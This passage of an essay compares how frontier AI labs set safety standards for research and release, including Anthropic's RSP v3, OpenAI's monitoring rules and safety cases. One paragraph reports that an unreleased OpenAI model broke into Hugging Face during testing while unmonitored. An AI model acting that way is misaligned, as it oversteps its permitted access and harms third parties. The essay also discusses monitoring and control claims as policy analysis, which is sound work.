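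Anthropic had other reasons that are easier to check. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) cited a RAND report that described the highest level of model security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". A company that had promised such security would have to stop, break its promise or quietly redefine it. Anthropic said it could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined their purpose. An absolute standard can therefore excuse too much as well, if the company that has to meet it also writes it.

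Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous among those that were abandoned. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* judges it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Comparison with rivals would then weaken companies' promises in the same way that it can weaken their safeguards.

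Neither policy fully predicts what the company behind it will do. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to work on new protections. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. So a company can hold back alone even after giving up a general promise to do so. But six weeks is a modest test compared with the open-ended halt that an absolute limit might require.

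Google DeepMind also has a framework, which Anthropic describes as broadly similar to its own original policy. Google DeepMind's safety plan, led by Shah, relies on safety cases for deciding whether to deploy a system.

### One standard for research, another for release

A natural compromise is to choose research agendas by comparing them with their rivals, but to release a system only if it meets an absolute standard. This follows Laudan's distinction between pursuing a theory and accepting it, and reflects the fact that a bad release can do much more harm than a bad grant.

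The compromise works well for a small theoretical project or a study of human judges, but less well when the research itself is dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A rule about releases would not have helped, because the model had not been released.

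OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning, which increases the computing power needed by about 20%. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November the company required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release. The absolute standard has to apply from the point at which a system could do serious harm, which may be long before anyone outside the company can use it.

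The compromise also breaks down when a laboratory funds research in order to justify a release. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists five claims that could help to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm:

- The model can't carry out the harmful tasks by itself.
- It reliably applies human values in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- People and other AI systems would catch harmful actions in time.
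- It lacks the access it would need.

A company that needs only one of these claims has a reason to fund whichever is cheapest to support. This relative choice is sensible for a research manager, but it determines what evidence will be available for the absolute test. Suppose a model is unsafe, and a research team working on any one claim has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the claim holds and is enough to establish safety. If five teams make independent mistakes and the company releases the model when any team reaches that conclusion, the chance of a wrongful release is 41%. If the company requires all five to reach it, the chance is 0.001%. Correlated mistakes would bring these figures closer together. Each team may have done honest work to the same standard in both cases.

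Research also often fails to give a clear answer. Anthropic found that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. A company can release the model if critics must show that it is dangerous, but needs safeguards strong enough for the worse possibility if the company itself must show that the model is safe. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and OpenAI says it has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

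A company could limit the damage by deciding before the research begins which results would block a release, and by giving the final judgement to people who did not choose or pay for the research. Anthropic's policy requires outside experts to review its risk reports in some circumstances, though Anthropic appoints the experts. Anthropic also sets itself a looser test than a safety case, since the reports explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. For the industry, it recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough.
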